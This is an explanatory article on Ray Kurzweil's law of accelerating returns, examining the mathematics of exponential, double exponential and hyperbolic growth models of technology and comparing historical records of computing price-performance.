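# The Law of Accelerating Returns and the Predictability of Technological Change

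## What does the law of accelerating returns claim, and where did it come from?

The law of accelerating returns is the claim that the pace and products of technological evolution grow at least exponentially, because each stage of technology supplies better tools for making the next. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built early machines for reading print and recognizing speech, named the law in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Computers are the standard illustration. Engineers drew the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand. Kurzweil (2004) points out in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* that half a century later, engineers designed new computers on workstations that worked out many of the details.

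The claim matters mostly for forecasting. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that most forecasters assume the pace of change will stay constant, and so underestimate how much will change over several decades. Like the roboticist Hans Moravec before him, he also used the trend to predict when machines would become as intelligent as people.

### Growth curves and Moore's law

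Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every unit of time, so the quantity's doubling time stays constant. For example, savings that earn 7 percent a year double in about ten years and double again in the next ten. On an ordinary graph, exponential growth looks almost flat at first and then very steep, so people usually plot it on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios and exponential growth is a straight line. Kurzweil gives the example of the internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s without the public noticing. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million, also in two years. On a logarithmic scale, the two increases have the same height.

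In double exponential growth, the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially. The quantity becomes enormous very fast but is finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. The equation then gives an infinite value at a definite date, called the finite-time singularity. An S-curve starts out nearly exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Its standard form is the logistic function, in which the percentage growth rate falls as the quantity nears the ceiling.

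The table starts each curve at 1 and follows it for six steps of time, t.

| Growth | t = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1 + t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Exponential, 2^t | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 13.9 | 24.4 | 39.3 |
| Double exponential, 2^(2^t − 1) | 1 | 2 | 8 | 128 | 32,768 | 2.1 billion | 9.2 billion billion |
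| Hyperbolic, 6/(6 − t) | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | infinite |

At step three the S-curve is only about 6 percent below the exponential, so the two would be hard to tell apart in slightly noisy data. By step ten the exponential has reached 1,024 and the S-curve 91. The hyperbolic curve does not overtake the straight line until after step five, although each doubling takes half as long as the one before: three steps, then one and a half, then three quarters.

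Moore's law is the most familiar exponential trend in technology. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the period to two years. Strictly, the law covers only the number of transistors on a chip, though people now use the name for almost any exponential improvement. Kurzweil prefers to track price-performance, the amount of calculation a fixed sum of money buys, because it reflects improvements, such as better circuit design, that a transistor count misses.

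### From coal to computers

The idea that history speeds up by a measurable ratio is older than the computer. In *A Law of Acceleration*, the American historian Henry Adams (1904) estimated that the world's coal output, measured as useful power, had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this ratio against the power of ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could hire the use of 30,000 horsepower to cross the Atlantic, and halving that figure every decade gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough. He had no such data for the eighteenth century, so he assumed a doubling time of 25 or 50 years. In his view, the exact period hardly mattered once the acceleration was accepted. He concluded that, at this rate, every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power.

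Five years later Adams tried a stranger formula. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), he divided the history of thought into phases, each lasting the square root of the number of years in the one before. A mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, led to an electric phase of about seventeen and a half years and then an "ethereal" phase of about four, so that thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted another century, the limit moved to about 2025. These dates depend on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the same formula applied to months gives an electric phase of only five years.

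Buckminster Fuller, the architect of the geodesic dome, approached the subject from engineering. His *Nine Chains to the Moon* (1938) introduced the word "ephemeralization" for doing more and more with less. *Dymaxion Utopia*, Time's review from the week after publication, counted 22 prophecies in the book for the following decade. In *Profile of the Industrial Revolution*, Fuller later used the discovery dates of the 92 chemical elements as a measure of industrial history. A drawback of this measure is that the curve has to flatten as the list runs out, however fast science is moving.

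The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann*, a memoir of the mathematician by his friend and colleague Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Kurzweil prints the sentence in quotation marks as von Neumann's own, but it is Ulam's summary. It contains no date and no mention of intelligent machines; others added both later. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s of an "intelligence explosion" in which machines would design their own successors, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the Singularity in a 1986 novel and a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium.

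In articles from the 1970s and in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec extended the graph of Moore's law backward to machines that had no chips and forward to technologies that did not yet exist. If the trend was already under way in the days of mechanical calculators, it had survived earlier changes of hardware and has some chance of surviving the next one, whereas a trend that began with the integrated circuit might well end with it. Moravec compared the extended trend with an estimate of the human brain's computing power and sketched a future in which robots begin to evolve as a new kind of species around 2030 to 2040.

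Kurzweil adopted the graph and proposed a theory to explain it. He followed the 1999 book and the 2001 essay with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 and a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, in 2024. He uses "the Singularity" to mean change too fast for unaided humans to follow. In the sequel, he repeats that the word is a metaphor and that he does not expect any rate of change to become infinite.

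### Five claims in one law

Kurzweil presents the law as a single chain of reasoning, from the first cells to future computers. It contains at least five claims, and evidence can bear on each of them separately:

1. The price-performance of computing grows exponentially.
2. The growth rate itself rises, so that the growth is double exponential.
3. When one paradigm, meaning one technical approach to a task, runs out of room, another takes over and the overall growth continues.
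4. The same pattern holds for technology in general and for biological evolution.
5. The trend is regular enough to date the arrival of human-level machines.

Kurzweil's evidence for exponential growth in computing was a plot of 49 calculators and computers, starting with the electromechanical machines used in the 1890 US census. He expected a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but the line curved upward. Calculations per second per $1,000 had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He argues that the line curves because people spend more on improving computing as it becomes cheaper and more useful, which raises the growth rate itself. He gave equations for this feedback in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*.

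In the 2024 book, Kurzweil describes the trend from 1939 to 2023 as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, without the earlier bend, and with a doubling about every sixteen months. This is exponential growth at a roughly constant rate, and the doubling is slower than the one he reported in 2001. If the newer graph is right, growth is still exponential, but there is much less reason to believe that its rate is rising.

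The claim about paradigms answers an old objection that every exponential trend ends when it exhausts its resources, as the growth of a rabbit population does in a new habitat. Kurzweil accepts this for any single technology. In his view, Moore's law is an S-curve, and so was the shrinking of vacuum tubes, which stopped when engineers could no longer make the tubes smaller and keep the vacuum. By then, transistors were already used in portable radios. He argues that as a paradigm matures, money flows into its possible successors, and that the long exponential trend is a series of S-curves. He counts five paradigms in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Four transitions are a small sample from which to predict a fifth with confidence, though the incentive to invest in successors gives some reason to expect one.

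The evidence is much looser for evolution and for technology as a whole. Kurzweil points to shrinking intervals between major steps: billions of years for the first cells, tens of millions for the Cambrian burst of new animal forms, and hundreds of thousands for *Homo sapiens*. For modern technology he shows many logarithmic plots, including ones for memory, disk storage, internet hosts and scientific citations in nanotechnology. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, on the forum LessWrong, objects that he picked his examples and left out the many technologies that don't follow the law. This is a fair criticism of his method, since no number of chosen successes can establish a rule about all technology. In 2024 Kurzweil gave a short, narrower definition of the law, in which information technologies become exponentially cheaper.

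AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the 2005 argument, finds that the date of 2045 for the Singularity rests largely on extrapolated hardware and a guess at how much machine computation it would take to transform society. Kurzweil's dates therefore depend very little on his beliefs about cells or about technologies other than computers, but they depend a good deal on whether the software arrives with the hardware. Kurzweil calls enough hardware necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence, and he expects the software to come chiefly from reverse engineering the brain.

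### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

Kurzweil's most quoted number is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. It follows from a single assumption, that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. Let the rate in 2000 be one year of progress per calendar year. It is then two in 2010, four in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches at its end gives

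10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

This is too generous, because the first year of each decade gets credit for a speed that arrives only with the last. If the rate rises smoothly, it stands at 2^(t/10) after t years, and the progress made in T years is the area under that curve:

(10 / ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1).

For a century the formula gives about 14,800 years.

Several of his other figures fit the end-of-decade method. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted a century of progress in 25 calendar years, and 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 is exactly 100. Integrating smooth growth gives about 67 years of progress in that time, and reaching 100 takes nearly 30 years. The Long Now Foundation's *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), a summary of a talk he gave, predicts 10,000 years of change in the next 90 years. End-of-decade counting gives 10,220 and integration about 7,400. In 2001 he put the progress of the whole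 twentieth century at 25 years' worth, and in 2004 he put it at 20. The end-of-decade method run backward gives 19.98, and integration gives 14.4.

In his article *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil expects another 20 years' worth of progress by 2014 and the same again in only seven more years. These figures do not fit a rate that doubles every decade. End-of-decade counting would give 36 and 32 years of progress, and smooth growth gives about 24 in each period, so his short-range figures are if anything cautious. A reader might wrongly conclude that the interval keeps halving, from fourteen years to seven to three and a half, but that would be a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity in 2028. With a rate that doubles every decade, successive 20-year portions of progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and progress never becomes infinite.

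The choice between 20,460 and 14,800 makes little practical difference, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. The century brings about 890 years of progress if the rate doubles every 20 years, and about 216 if it doubles every 50.

### What a year of progress could be

This arithmetic doesn't specify what is doubling. *How Much Progress?*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, takes progress to mean some advance in knowledge, understanding or well-being. If the rate of progress has always doubled every decade, growing by about 7 percent a year, then each decade brings as much progress as all earlier time together. The years from 1992 to 2002 would have brought as much as everything from a million BC to 1992, which the post finds absurd. Kurzweil can partly answer this, because he holds that the acceleration itself has increased.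 If earlier doublings took longer, the distant past adds up to more. But the more slowly the rate rose before 2000, the harder it is to maintain that the whole twentieth century amounted to only 20 years of progress at the 2000 rate.

Economic output can at least be measured, and Econlib (2005) published an interpretation of the law in terms of productivity, in which growth of 3.5 percent a year in the decade to 2005 would become 7 percent in the next decade and 14 percent in the decade to 2025. No large economy's productivity growth came close to 14 percent a year. The law's implications for output also depend on how a year of progress is defined. Suppose that a year of progress at the old rate means 2 percent more output per person. If every such year adds the same fixed amount, 20,000 of them make people about 400 times richer, which is extraordinary but conceivable. If each year instead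 adds 2 percent to the level already reached, output grows by a factor of about 10^172, which far exceeds the estimated 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

Kurzweil himself measures change in paradigm shifts, and he says that the time a shift takes is halving every decade. His examples do not fit that rate. He estimates that a shift took a century or two around the year 1000 and only a few years around 2000. If "a few" means four, halving every decade implies that a shift took 128 years in 1950 and about 4,100 years in 1900, far longer than his estimate for the Middle Ages. Going from a century to four years takes fewer than five halvings, which his examples spread over a thousand years.

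Computing offers the clearest unit of progress, the doubling of price-performance. According to the 2001 essay, computers went from a third of a doubling per year in the early twentieth century to one doubling per year by the century's end. That is a threefold increase, whereas a rate that doubled every decade would have risen about 500-fold over the same period. If progress is instead measured by the absolute amount of calculation per dollar added each year, its rate was doubling every year by 2001, or increasing about a thousandfold per decade. Neither measure matches Kurzweil's claim that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. However, his dates for human-level machines do not depend on the 20,000-year figure, because he calculates them directly from price-performance.

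## Why would progress speed up, and does the mathematics lead to a singularity?

The law of accelerating returns rests on two feedback loops. Better tools make it faster to build the next ones, and cheaper, more useful technology attracts more money for improving it. Kurzweil finds the first loop in biology too, where DNA digitally recorded the results of evolution, and the body plans of the Cambrian period allowed organs such as the brain to evolve faster.

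Neither loop guarantees acceleration, because the next improvement may be harder than the last. The outcome depends on how much faster the work goes when the tools become twice as good. If it goes exactly twice as fast, growth is exponential. If it goes less than twice as fast, the percentage growth rate falls, though absolute progress may still accelerate. For example, if tools have to become four times as good to double the speed of the work, their quality rises with the square of time. If the work goes more than twice as fast, growth is faster than exponential and may reach infinity at a definite date. Kurzweil's and Moravec's equations differ mainly on this point.

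### Kurzweil's equations

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil relates two quantities. V is the power of a computer of fixed cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dW/dt = abW.

Here dW/dt is the rate at which W changes, and a and b are constants. Since knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its current amount, the solution is ordinary exponential growth, W = W₀e^(abt), where W₀ is the initial amount of knowledge.

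To make the growth rate rise, he adds N, the amount that society spends on computation, and lets it grow exponentially at a rate s. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N times V. If g is the growth rate of knowledge at the start, then

dW/dt = g e^(st) W.

Dividing by W shows that the percentage growth rate is g e^(st), which itself grows exponentially. Adding up this rate from time 0 to time t gives

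W = W₀ exp[(g/s)(e^(st) − 1)].

This is a double exponential, with one exponential inside the exponent of another. The essay instead prints a formula of the form (C^(pt))^(qt), which equals C^(pqt²) because raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents. This grows more slowly than a double exponential. At equally spaced times, its growth rate rises in the proportions 1, 2, 3, 4, whereas a double exponential's can rise in the proportions 1, 2, 4, 8. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* has the correct solution.

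The slip did not affect Kurzweil's dates, because he took them from a curve that he had fitted to historical machines. On this curve, calculations per second per $1,000 are

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11),

which reaches his estimate for one human brain, 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, late in 2023. The curve is a double exponential whose growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century.

This slow rise is hard to reconcile with the model. If the growth rate is proportional to N, spending on computation should also have risen only 3.4-fold in a century, or about 1.2 percent a year. Kurzweil put the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. Running the model backward gives about $280 billion for 1900, but the industry then consisted of a few makers of adding and tabulating machines. Actual spending must have grown much faster than the growth rate it was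 supposed to drive, which suggests strongly diminishing returns.

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg asks why N, the spending on computing, should follow a steady exponential of its own instead of responding to knowledge. Kurzweil argues that cheaper computing attracts more spending, but in his equations spending grows at the same rate however good computers become. If spending instead doubled whenever price-performance rose tenfold, N would be proportional to V^0.3 and dW/dt to W^1.3, so knowledge would reach infinity at a finite date. Growth in Kurzweil's model stays finite only because his equations omit this feedback.

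### Moravec's equations

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, started from a stronger assumption, that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power by a fixed factor, so that V = e^W. He reasoned that the effects of independent innovations multiply. A sorting method might halve the computation a task needs, a processor design might get twice the computation from the same number of gates, and a circuit technique might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together they would make a computer eight times as powerful.

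Moravec scaled all his quantities to avoid constants and tried different kinds of research workforce. In the second and third rows of the table, t is negative and rises to zero.

| Researchers | Assumptions | Computing power, V | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | V = e^W, dW/dt = 1 | e^t | exponential growth |
| Computers only | V = e^W, dW/dt = V | −1/t | infinite at t = 0 |
| People and computers | V = e^W, dW/dt = 1 + V | 1/(e^(−t) − 1) | infinite at t = 0 |
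| People and computers | V = W², dW/dt = 1 + V | tan²(t) | infinite at t = π/2 |

If only people do the research, computing power follows a regular Moore's law. Moravec thought it most realistic that people keep working at a steady pace while computers gradually overtake them, as in the third row. In this case, if one period is the doubling time of computing power with people only, computers contribute about a thousandth as much as people ten periods before the singularity, a third as much two periods before, and exactly as much one period before. If that doubling time is two years, computing power becomes infinite two years after computers begin to do half of the research.

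Moravec called V = e^W "surely too optimistic". Much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching a growing stock of knowledge may take more and more computation. He therefore weakened the assumption, replacing W in the exponent with its square root and then its fourth root, but the singularity remained. Growth slowed to an exponential only when he set V equal to W.

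He then tried V = W², because the power of each computer and the number of computers might both grow in proportion to knowledge. The solution is W = tan(t), which becomes infinite when t reaches π/2, or about 1.57. People working alone would have raised W from zero to only 1.57 by then.

A model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 gives similar results in calendar years. In Sandberg's account, money buys computing power, which enlarges the effective community of computer scientists, and computing power per dollar grows at a rate proportional to the size of that community. The model counts time from the point when machines have roughly human problem-solving ability and computing power per dollar is doubling every four years. At the highest of three spending levels, the singularity comes in less than five years. With a tenth of the money it takes about 11 years, and with a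 hundredth a little over 21. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore lengthens the time to the singularity less than fivefold.

### Any exponent above one

Moravec could not at first solve the cases between V = W and V = W². Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found a form that covers them:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), with x = 1 at the start, has the solution x = (n/(n − t))^n.

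The solution becomes infinite at t = n, where n is 1 for an exponent of 2, 10 for an exponent of 1.1, and 100 for an exponent of 1.01. As the exponent approaches one, the singularity moves further into the future, but it disappears only when the exponent is exactly one and the solution becomes e^t.

When n = 10, the first doubling lasts 0.67 units of time, and each later doubling takes 6.7 percent less time than the one before. These times form a geometric series that adds up to exactly 10, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten units of time.

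Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. Moravec also tried dx/dt = x(1 + log x), where log is the natural logarithm, and got the double exponential x = exp(e^t − 1). On this curve, the hundredth doubling takes about a hundredth of a time unit and the thousandth about a thousandth. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings take infinite time. If the factor (1 + log x) is squared, the doubling times shrink roughly in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The sum of these times is finite, so x becomes infinite in finite time.

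Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a general test for whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date. If dx/dt = f(x) and f(x) is always positive, a small gain dx takes a time of dx/f(x). The curve reaches infinity at a finite date only if the sum of these times, from the starting value of x to infinity, is finite. A narrow range of functions, such as x log x, produces growth that is faster than exponential but slower than hyperbolic, and for these the sum is infinite. Ord argues that economists' models of AI improving AI have overlooked these functions because the models allow only powers of x.

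The next table compares three curves that start at 1 with the same growth rate.

| t | Exponential, e^t | Hyperbolic, exponent 1.1 | Double exponential, exp(e^t − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 9.3 | 595 |
| 5 | 148 | 1,024 | 10^64 |
| 9 | 8,103 | 10^10 | 10^3,519 |
| 9.9 | 19,930 | 10^20 | 10^8,655 |
| 10 | 22,026 | infinite | 10^9,566 |

Only the hyperbolic curve has a singularity, yet the double exponential is far above it almost the whole way, and the hyperbola catches up only about 10^−955 of a unit before the singularity. With other constants, the double exponential could grow much more slowly. Whether a curve has a singularity is therefore a very poor guide to how fast it climbs through levels that a real technology could reach.

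### Which exponent is plausible?

Moravec, Kurzweil and Vinge discussed these equations in letters published as *Singularity Math Trialogue*. In a passage quoted by Sandberg, Kurzweil found it hard to justify in theory why knowledge should grow at a rate equal to its size raised to a power greater than one. He thought he could justify one factor proportional to knowledge and another proportional to its logarithm. With k for knowledge, this gives dk/dt = k(1 + log k), which again produces double exponential growth.

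Kurzweil bases his case for the logarithm on networks. If the number of internet users doubles, the internet's value to each user rises only slightly, so he put the total value of a network of n users at n log n. By this rule, growth from one million users to two million raises the total value 2.1-fold. Under the better-known rule of Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, total value is proportional to n² and would rise fourfold.

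The network argument is a reasonable account of how useful a network is to its users, but Kurzweil does not derive from it how fast people or machines make discoveries. The argument also has to be very precise, since squaring the logarithmic factor is enough to bring back the singularity. Moravec's reason for V = W², that computers become both better and more numerous, at least concerns the means of doing research, though he too assumed the proportions.

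Economists sometimes call exponential growth a knife-edge case, because it requires an exponent of exactly one, and an exponent picked at random would almost never be that. This would make Kurzweil's equation look even less likely, because x log x eventually grows faster than x but slower than x raised to any power above one. Ord replies that this argument depends on growth following a power law. If the form of the equation is itself unknown, and x log x has some chance of being right, a double exponential is no longer so unlikely.

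Another reason Kurzweil rejects exponents above one, given in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, is that he finds it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with apparently finite matter and energy. But finite resources also rule out unlimited exponential growth. The laws of physics limit a system one meter in size with a mass of one kilogram to about 10^43 bits of information. If x counted the bits in such a system, starting from one, the double exponential in the table would exceed this limit at t = 4.6, but the hyperbola would not exceed it until t = 9.9995.

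The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen used a similar argument to exclude every exponent except one. They called a growth equation plausible only if knowledge never becomes infinite in finite time and did not start from zero at a finite date in the past. Sandberg objects that a simplified model does not have to hold for all time. A hyperbola can describe growth well for a long period, even if something always stops growth before it becomes infinite. This seems right, so the choice between the curves has to rest on evidence about growth so far.

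Kurzweil suggested in the letters that the data might be enough to justify a double exponential, but his own figures are too coarse to distinguish one from a hyperbola. He reported doubling times for computing of three years, two years and one year, which belong roughly to 1930, 1958 and 2001. On a hyperbola, the doubling time falls in a straight line, and a line through the first and last figures gives 2.2 years for 1958. On a double exponential, the doubling time falls by a constant percentage per year, which gives 1.9 years. The reported two years lies between them. If both curves are continued, the hyperbola becomes infinite around 2036, while computing on the double exponential still takes about seven months to double.

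Moravec noted that his curve for computers working alone might be mistaken for an exponential at one stage before the singularity. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) adds randomness to a hyperbolic model of AI research, because the plain equation can't be used to estimate how uncertain the singularity's date is or how early an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth.

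### Logarithmic returns

All these models assume that more knowledge or computing power speeds up research at least proportionally. Some critics expect a much smaller effect. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the philosophers and AI researchers who expect self-improving machines to quickly become far more intelligent than people have not adequately supported the growth they assume.

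In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote that he knew of no theoretical basis for an infinite growth rate, and that virtually nothing in nature or human society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment that the human population once grew by 0.001 percent a year, and later by 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent. This is a good counterexample to Felten's second claim, though Christiano agreed that growth rates cannot rise indefinitely.

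Felten's next post on the Princeton CITP blog uses chess as a model of diminishing returns. The Elo ratings of chess programs, the standard measure of playing strength, rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing capacity and algorithm performance grew exponentially. If designing better machines has similarly diminishing returns, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Intelligence at time T is then roughly proportional to T log T, which grows only slightly faster than a straight line.

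But the chess result depends on the choice of scale. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64 percent of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. The same history is therefore a straight line in Elo points and an exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Applying the result to self-improvement would require knowing which scale corresponds to the speed of designing machines, and we can't learn that from chess.

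Vinge had considered a similar obstacle in 1998, when he imagined an essay from the year 2050 explaining why the Singularity had never happened. Under a principle he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, so exponential progress in hardware would bring only linear progress in what computers can do. Vinge did not claim that the principle was true. He would bet on it if programmers kept to deterministic methods and large systems kept failing, but he thought the Singularity was more likely if the most powerful systems came from non-deterministic, biological approaches. Today's leading AI systems are much closer to the second description, because they are neural networks that developers train on data instead of programming line by line.

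Falling returns do not always remove the singularity. Many recent models of AI research lower the exponent to account for ideas getting harder to find, and in some of them it stays above one. For illustration, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* uses estimates that give an exponent of about 1.39. At that value, the model reaches infinity in less than four doubling times, measured at the starting rate of growth.

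Kay Hamacher criticized the Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil models for treating the economy as one smooth quantity and ignoring competition, coordination problems and the allocation of resources. According to Sandberg, Hamacher proposed a model in which supply and demand adjust in steps, and prices can stabilize, cycle or become chaotic. In a chaotic market, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so forecasts fail beyond a certain horizon even though no quantity becomes infinite.

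### What happens before infinity

What Vinge meant by the Singularity is closer to a loss of predictability than to infinite growth. Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature: accelerating change, self-improving technology, an intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, a transition to a new form of organization, a crisis caused by complexity, the point where an S-curve begins to slow, and infinite progress. He puts Kurzweil's law under accelerating change and self-improving technology. The Moravec and Solomonoff models belong under both of these and under infinite progress, which Sandberg notes few if any people think plausible.

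The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford argued in 1998 that a simple "resistive term" can remove any singularity, and that such terms always exist, in the form of glitches, failures of power and support, and the laws of physics. Vinge agreed that nothing had to become infinite. He had borrowed "singularity" from physics and mathematics to mean a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. He added that some barriers that seem fixed might turn out to be misconceptions. Nielsen (1998), in *Singularity*, replied that a superintelligence might get around the obstacles, and that interruptions might be only temporary.

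Benford is right about the mathematics, but how much a resistive term limits growth depends on its size. The equation dx/dt = x² has a singularity. Subtracting a millionth of x³ removes it, and growth levels off as x approaches one million. Until x gets near that level, the curve is almost the same as the hyperbola. A resistive term can therefore remove the singularity and still allow a millionfold increase. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also describes an S-curve as the expected outcome, because friction and limits in natural systems usually slow growth long before a singularity. For example, several researchers fitted a hyperbola to world population, but population has not followed that curve since 1970.

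A study of cities by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, also in Sandberg's survey, connects this kind of limit with Kurzweil's paradigms. Wealth creation and innovation rise more than proportionally with a city's population, so growth heads toward a singularity until resources run short and the city begins to decline. A major innovation resets the limit and starts another cycle. But the larger the city at the start of a cycle, the shorter the cycle, so a succession of innovations or paradigms can keep growth going only if people find new ones faster and faster.

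Ord identifies a more basic limit, the time needed to complete one round of the feedback loop, which he calls the generation time. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, so growth cannot become infinite, however large the improvement in each round. A singularity requires the generation time to shrink rapidly toward zero.

Suppose that each round doubles a system's capability and halves the length of the next round, and that the first round takes a year. Infinitely many rounds would then fit into two years. If experiments or manufacturing prevent any round from taking less than a day, the system reaches this limit after nine rounds, when it is 512 times as capable as at the start. From then on it grows exponentially, doubling every day and increasing about a thousandfold every ten days.

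## Has computing improved at an accelerating rate?

Over the twentieth century as a whole, computing improved at an accelerating rate. The price of a calculation fell slowly before the Second World War, quickly after it, and fastest between about 1985 and 2005. Since then it has fallen more slowly, even on the specialized chips that now run AI. Kurzweil sees the earlier acceleration as one smooth curve, while other researchers find long stretches of steady growth separated by sudden changes of pace.

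### Three records of cheaper computing

Kurzweil's chart covers 49 machines, priced in constant dollars, from the census tabulators of 1890 to personal computers. They include a wartime codebreaking machine made of relays, the vacuum-tube computer that CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election, and the transistor computers used in the first space launches. Kurzweil reports that the doubling time fell from three years to two, then to one. He also points out that the first million instructions per second per $1,000 took ninety years to reach, whereas by 2001 computers were gaining another million every day. This daily gain is weaker evidence of acceleration than it sounds, because any exponential with a constant doubling time also adds more each day than the day before.

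The formula Kurzweil fitted to the chart matches the first two doubling times but not the third. It gives an average doubling time of 2.8 years for 1910 to 1950 and 2.0 years for 1950 to 1966. But it gives 1.2 years for 2000 and does not reach one year until 2015.

The database researcher Jim Gray drew a similar chart for his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?* (Gray, 1999), using some of Moravec's data. He found that performance per dollar doubled every seven years from 1890 to 1960, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year after that. He put hardware gains since 1985 at 60 percent a year and software gains at 40 percent, so hardware alone would have doubled performance per dollar about every year and a half. Gray and Kurzweil agree that progress sped up, but they differ greatly on the early period. Between 1910 and 1950, Gray's seven-year doubling makes computing about 50 times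 cheaper, while Kurzweil's three-year doubling makes it about 10,000 times cheaper.

The economist William Nordhaus collected far more data in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which covers the price and performance of 253 devices. He measured performance relative to a person calculating by hand. He rated the earliest machines by how fast they added, later ones by formulas that include multiplication and memory, and still later ones by benchmark programs. He spread each machine's price over its working life, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year. By this measure, a unit of computing power cost about seven trillion times less in 2006 than in 1850.

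The table converts all three records into the time, in years, that it took for a dollar to buy twice as much computation.

| Period | Kurzweil's formula | Gray | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 3.1 (from 1900) | 7 | about 115 |
| 1945–1955 | 2.2 | 7 | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.1 |

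Nordhaus's figure of 115 years is very uncertain, because the early rate of progress in his regression was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When he grouped the machines by period instead, costs before 1940 fell by about 1 to 4 percent a year, which means doubling times of roughly 18 to 63 years. He also warned that estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three, but an error of that size is too small to reconcile his data with Kurzweil's formula, which implies that computing became about 6,000 times cheaper between 1900 and 1940. Kurzweil's choice of famous machines may explain part of the difference. Ordinary office machines were still unimpressive after the war. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a champion abacus user averaged 75 seconds on addition problems that took the US Army's best electric calculator operator 120 seconds.

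Nordhaus found a sharp break in the trend, most likely in 1944, just before electronic machines replaced mechanical ones. After that, the doubling time lengthened for three decades, to more than three years between 1975 and 1985, and then fell below one year. He could not explain the slowdown. From 1945 to 2006, his rates average one doubling every eighteen months, close to the sixteen months that Kurzweil's 2024 book gives for 1939 to 2023. A steady exponential with large fluctuations therefore describes the postwar record about as well as a smooth acceleration does.

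Chaining so many measures together could have distorted a series that spans a factor of trillions. To check, Nordhaus had a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a modern Dell computer. The Dell was 470 billion times as fast as a person by the simple arithmetic formula, and 410 billion times as fast in his index. The choice of benchmark has a larger effect over short periods. For the same 30 personal computers, sold within eleven months, performance per dollar rose 24 percent a year on one standard benchmark and 38 percent on another.

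### Six technologies and four curves

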